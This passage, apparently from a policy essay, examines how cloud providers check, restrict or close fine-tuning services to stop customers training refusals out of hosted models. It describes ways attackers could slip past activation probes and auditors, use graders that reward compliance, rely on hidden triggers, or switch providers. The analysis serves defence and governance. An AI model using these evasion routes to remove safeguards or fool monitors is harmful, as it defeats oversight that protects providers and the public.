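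Youstra and colleagues also found that the signal for harm lies along many directions. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 or so probes were almost perfect, and later ones did better than chance until about the 300th. This could make the signal hard for an attacker to erase completely. But a single probe reads only one direction, so it could miss harmful prompts that show up along others. A provider might do better with several probes.

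Probes rely on white-box access to the model, which the provider has and its customers do not. The provider can run the same prompts through the model from before and after the job and compare the activations. For example, it could measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the original refusal direction, as Cao and colleagues did on open-weight models. Customers cannot see these measurements, so they cannot easily tell in advance whether a dataset will pass, though an attacker could practise on an open-weight model.

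This comparison shows changes only on the prompts that the provider chooses, so it could miss behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger. It also cannot show the customer's intent, since training on ordinary data can shrink the separation too. Lee and colleagues' detector, which looked for unusual weight changes instead, was also unreliable. Egler and colleagues left white-box tools for future work. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon do not mention comparing a model's activations before and after a job in their public documents, so it is unclear whether any of them does.

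### What checking costs in privacy

Companies often fine-tune models on confidential material, such as customer records or internal documents, and every check gives another person or system a chance to read it. Microsoft limits this by running its evaluations in private workspaces in the same region as the customer's service. It does not store training data for these evaluations and records only whether the model is "deployable or not deployable". Customers can also delete their uploaded data at any time. But Microsoft may then have little evidence to examine if a customer disputes a decision or misuses a model months later.

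Microsoft also restricts human review. Authorised employees can open only prompts and replies that its monitoring has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests from secure workstations, with a manager's approval. Some customers can get permission to opt out of human review and the storage it requires, though Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

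Amazon's policies show how much this balance can shift as models become more capable. In *Responsible use*, written for the first version of Nova, AWS promised that Bedrock would not store or review customers' prompts. For Claude Fable 5, Amazon keeps everything for up to 30 days, although some eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026.

Confidentiality between companies also makes it harder to catch someone who switches providers. Microsoft does not give OpenAI access to its customers' training data. If OpenAI rejected a malicious file, the customer could submit it to Microsoft, which might not know about the earlier attempt.

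Reviewing flagged fine-tuning jobs would intrude further on customers' privacy. In the example with 100,000 jobs, reviewers would examine the data behind 999 harmless jobs to find 56 malicious ones. The provider could reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers the auditor's report and the suspicious examples first, and opening the full file only if those don't settle the case.

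## Limiting who can fine-tune and which models they can change

Checks on individual jobs miss some attacks and delay some honest customers. A provider can rely less on these checks if it limits who can fine-tune, which models they can change and which training methods they can use, or if it stops selling fine-tuning. In 2026 OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service, while Google extended its own to newer models.

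### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI told customers about the closure on 7 May 2026, and the first restriction took effect the same day.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop working |
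| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" variants stop working |

Existing fine-tuned models run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI announced the January retirements on 14 October, five months after it announced the closure. A customer who starts a job on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. The closure covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so OpenAI could still tune models for particular companies under private contracts.

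OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that fewer uses require fine-tuning. The quoted passage does not mention safety.

The order of the steps fits that explanation because, like an ordinary commercial wind-down, it disrupts the heaviest users of fine-tuned models least. A new attacker could not gain access after May, but one with an active account could keep submitting jobs until January. Neither of the first two cut-offs depends on who the customer is or what they have trained.

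### Which models customers can still tune

Offering only weaker models for fine-tuning limits what an attacker can gain, because fine-tuning on a few examples removes refusals without making the model much more capable. The table shows the newest closed-weight model that each service lets customers fine-tune. The Microsoft and Amazon entries show what was available in June 2026, and the Amazon entry covers only Anthropic's models.

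| Service | Newest model on offer | Model dates from | Who can tune it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Invited customers |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Customers in general |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Customers in general |

Google offers fine-tuning of by far the most recent model. It opened supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash to customers on 20 November 2026, 79 days after releasing the model, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Customers waited five months for the full service with Gemini 3.5 Flash, although a preview began after about five weeks. Google has not announced fine-tuning for Gemini 4, its strongest series, which it began to release on 13 October. Gemini 3.8 Flash is only six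 weeks older than the first Gemini 4 model, though it belongs to Google's faster and cheaper Flash line.

Fine-tuning of Anthropic's models is much more restricted. When Amazon opened fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku to all customers, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described it as Anthropic's most compact model and Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. In June 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could tune it in only one AWS region. Amazon also lets customers tune several of its own Nova models. Claude Fable 5.2, which became available to Google Cloud customers in November 2026, is two years and eight months newer than Claude 3 Haiku.

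Customers may still be able to fine-tune a company's models through another provider after the company itself stops offering fine-tuning. In April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft (2026) extended training of OpenAI's o4-mini to customers in 13 regions. Microsoft also plans to run customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after it stops training new ones. It allows only companies that were already fine-tuning GPT-4o by 31 March 2026 to continue. A developer that wants to stop customers from fine-tuning a model has to get every company that hosts the model to agree.

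A model's age is only a rough guide to its ability, because a small new model can outperform a large old one. The risk of misuse depends on whether the hosted model is better than one the attacker could download and ablate. Claude 3 Haiku almost certainly isn't, because developers have been releasing newer open-weight models for more than two years, but Gemini 3.8 Flash might be. Google also documents no compulsory safety test of the fine-tuned model, so the most recent model on offer may have the weakest checks.

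### Which training methods they can use

A provider can also limit how customers train. Most of the attacks on hosted models used supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies replies for the model to imitate. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead supplies prompts and a grader that scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the training file and grader that a customer submits. Each example in the file ends with the user's message and has no reply for the model to copy. The grader can compare an answer with a reference text, use another model to judge it, or run up to 256 KB of the customer's own Python code without network access. Microsoft pauses a job once it has cost $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further limit on cost. Google offers a similar service in preview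 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

This method stops a customer from uploading harmful replies as training targets, but a grader can reward compliance as easily as accuracy. Such training might start slowly. Microsoft warns that rewards that are "too sparse or too uniform" teach a model little, and a model that refuses nearly every time would get nearly the same score every time. Suppose it complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and writes eight answers to each prompt. The chance that at least one of them complies is

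1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

so more than nine prompts in ten would teach it nothing about complying. The chance rises as training succeeds, though, and models refuse some requests less consistently than others. Offering only reinforcement fine-tuning would therefore slow some attackers without reliably stopping them. The provider would also have to inspect the grader, including any instructions to a model that does the grading, as well as the data.

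### Who may fine-tune

A provider can limit fine-tuning to selected customers, as Microsoft does with reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that this service had reached "gated GA", which means it is a finished product that only some customers can buy. Companies must ask their Microsoft account team for access. Microsoft does not publish its selection criteria, so it is unclear whether it restricts access for safety, for commercial reasons or because it has limited computing power.

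Invitation-only access can also be temporary. In June 2026, a customer posted a thread called *Allowlist request* on Google's developer forum, asking to join the list of customers who could tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google made that model generally available four months later. Such a restriction delays misuse and lets the provider watch a smaller group first, but it ends when the product leaves preview.

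Limiting eligibility makes the checks on each job more practical. Suppose invited customers submit 1,000 jobs instead of the 100,000 in the earlier example. An auditor with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 10 of them, and one person could review those in half a week at two hours each. An attacker also can't simply open a new account after the provider suspends the old one. The weak point is that an attacker could get in through an approved customer, using an employee or a stolen password, and the provider may look less closely at a company it has already vetted.

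Some customers have good reasons to want fewer refusals, and providers can vet them for access to more permissive models as an alternative to fine-tuning. A company testing its own network for weaknesses, for example, may need help that a model would normally refuse. Google Cloud offers more permissive versions of Gemini 4 to customers it has approved for defensive security work. Since September 2026 it has also offered a preview of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts default restrictions on four Claude models for verified organisations. Under these arrangements the provider decides which refusals to relax, whereas fine-tuning is harder to confine to one subject.

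### What closing a service gains and costs

Once a provider stops accepting fine-tuning jobs, nobody can use its API to train refusals out of its models. Attackers who only receive text then have to use jailbreak prompts, which don't remove the refusal training from the weights. Ending fine-tuning access also prevents customers from weakening refusals by accident.

How much honest customers lose from these limits depends on how well prompting can replace fine-tuning. Sawers quotes two industry figures who think most customers can do without fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the consultancy BitGN, says it works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI, thinks a small group of companies is training models more than ever while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests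 around them. Sawers's article appeared on the website of Tessl, which sells tools for that second approach, so its choice of sources may not be neutral.

Some customers disagree. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, on OpenAI's forum, a customer who creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 says that prompts and retrieved documents cannot produce a consistent personality. The customer who asked Google for access could find no more improvements to make through prompts and needed quick replies for live interviews. Another customer, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, worries about having "wasted money and compute" on a model that will stop working. These few complaints come from people with a reason to post, so they don't show how common such needs are.

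Limiting access also makes safety research harder. Qi and colleagues and Egler and colleagues ran their attacks through the same API that any customer could use. From January 2027, researchers will need OpenAI's approval or another company's service to do similar work on OpenAI's models. Open-weight models are an imperfect substitute. Emergent misalignment, for example, appeared consistently only in very large ones, which are expensive to train.

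A provider could reduce this loss by giving selected researchers the unscreened fine-tuning that Charnock and colleagues include in their second access level. Those researchers could still study the models, but they could not independently test the checks on ordinary customers, because the provider would know who was testing and could treat their fine-tuning jobs differently.

Customers who still need fine-tuning can move to open-weight models, which OpenAI's decision doesn't affect. Some will stay with a large host such as Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of open-weight models including Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's own gpt-oss-20b, and could check those jobs as well. But a customer whose job fails a check can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. No provider checks a job that someone runs on their own hardware, so a well-meaning company could accidentally train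 a model to stop refusing harmful requests and never find out.

Closing a fine-tuning service therefore helps most when the model is much more capable than anything an attacker could download. If open-weight models have already surpassed it, closure protects little and still pushes honest customers towards training that nobody checks. A provider could let anyone fine-tune its older models and reserve its strongest ones for vetted customers. Amazon's and Microsoft's offers in mid-2026 roughly followed this pattern, though possibly for other reasons.

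### Closing a service and recalling weights

OpenAI's closure will take 252 days from the first notice to the last scheduled shutdown, a pace the company chose to give customers time to adapt. A provider can act much faster in an emergency, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 for everyone.

OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-20b, because it has published the weights. Google Cloud set 21 October 2026 as the date to retire its hosted version, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it, as a thief could with stolen weights.

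The provider's power to withdraw a dangerous model also affects honest customers. A company that has tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI will lose its model on 14 January 2027, however well it works, while a company that has tuned gpt-oss-20b on its own hardware can keep its model for as long as it likes. This gives some customers a reason to choose open weights even when the closed-weight model is better.
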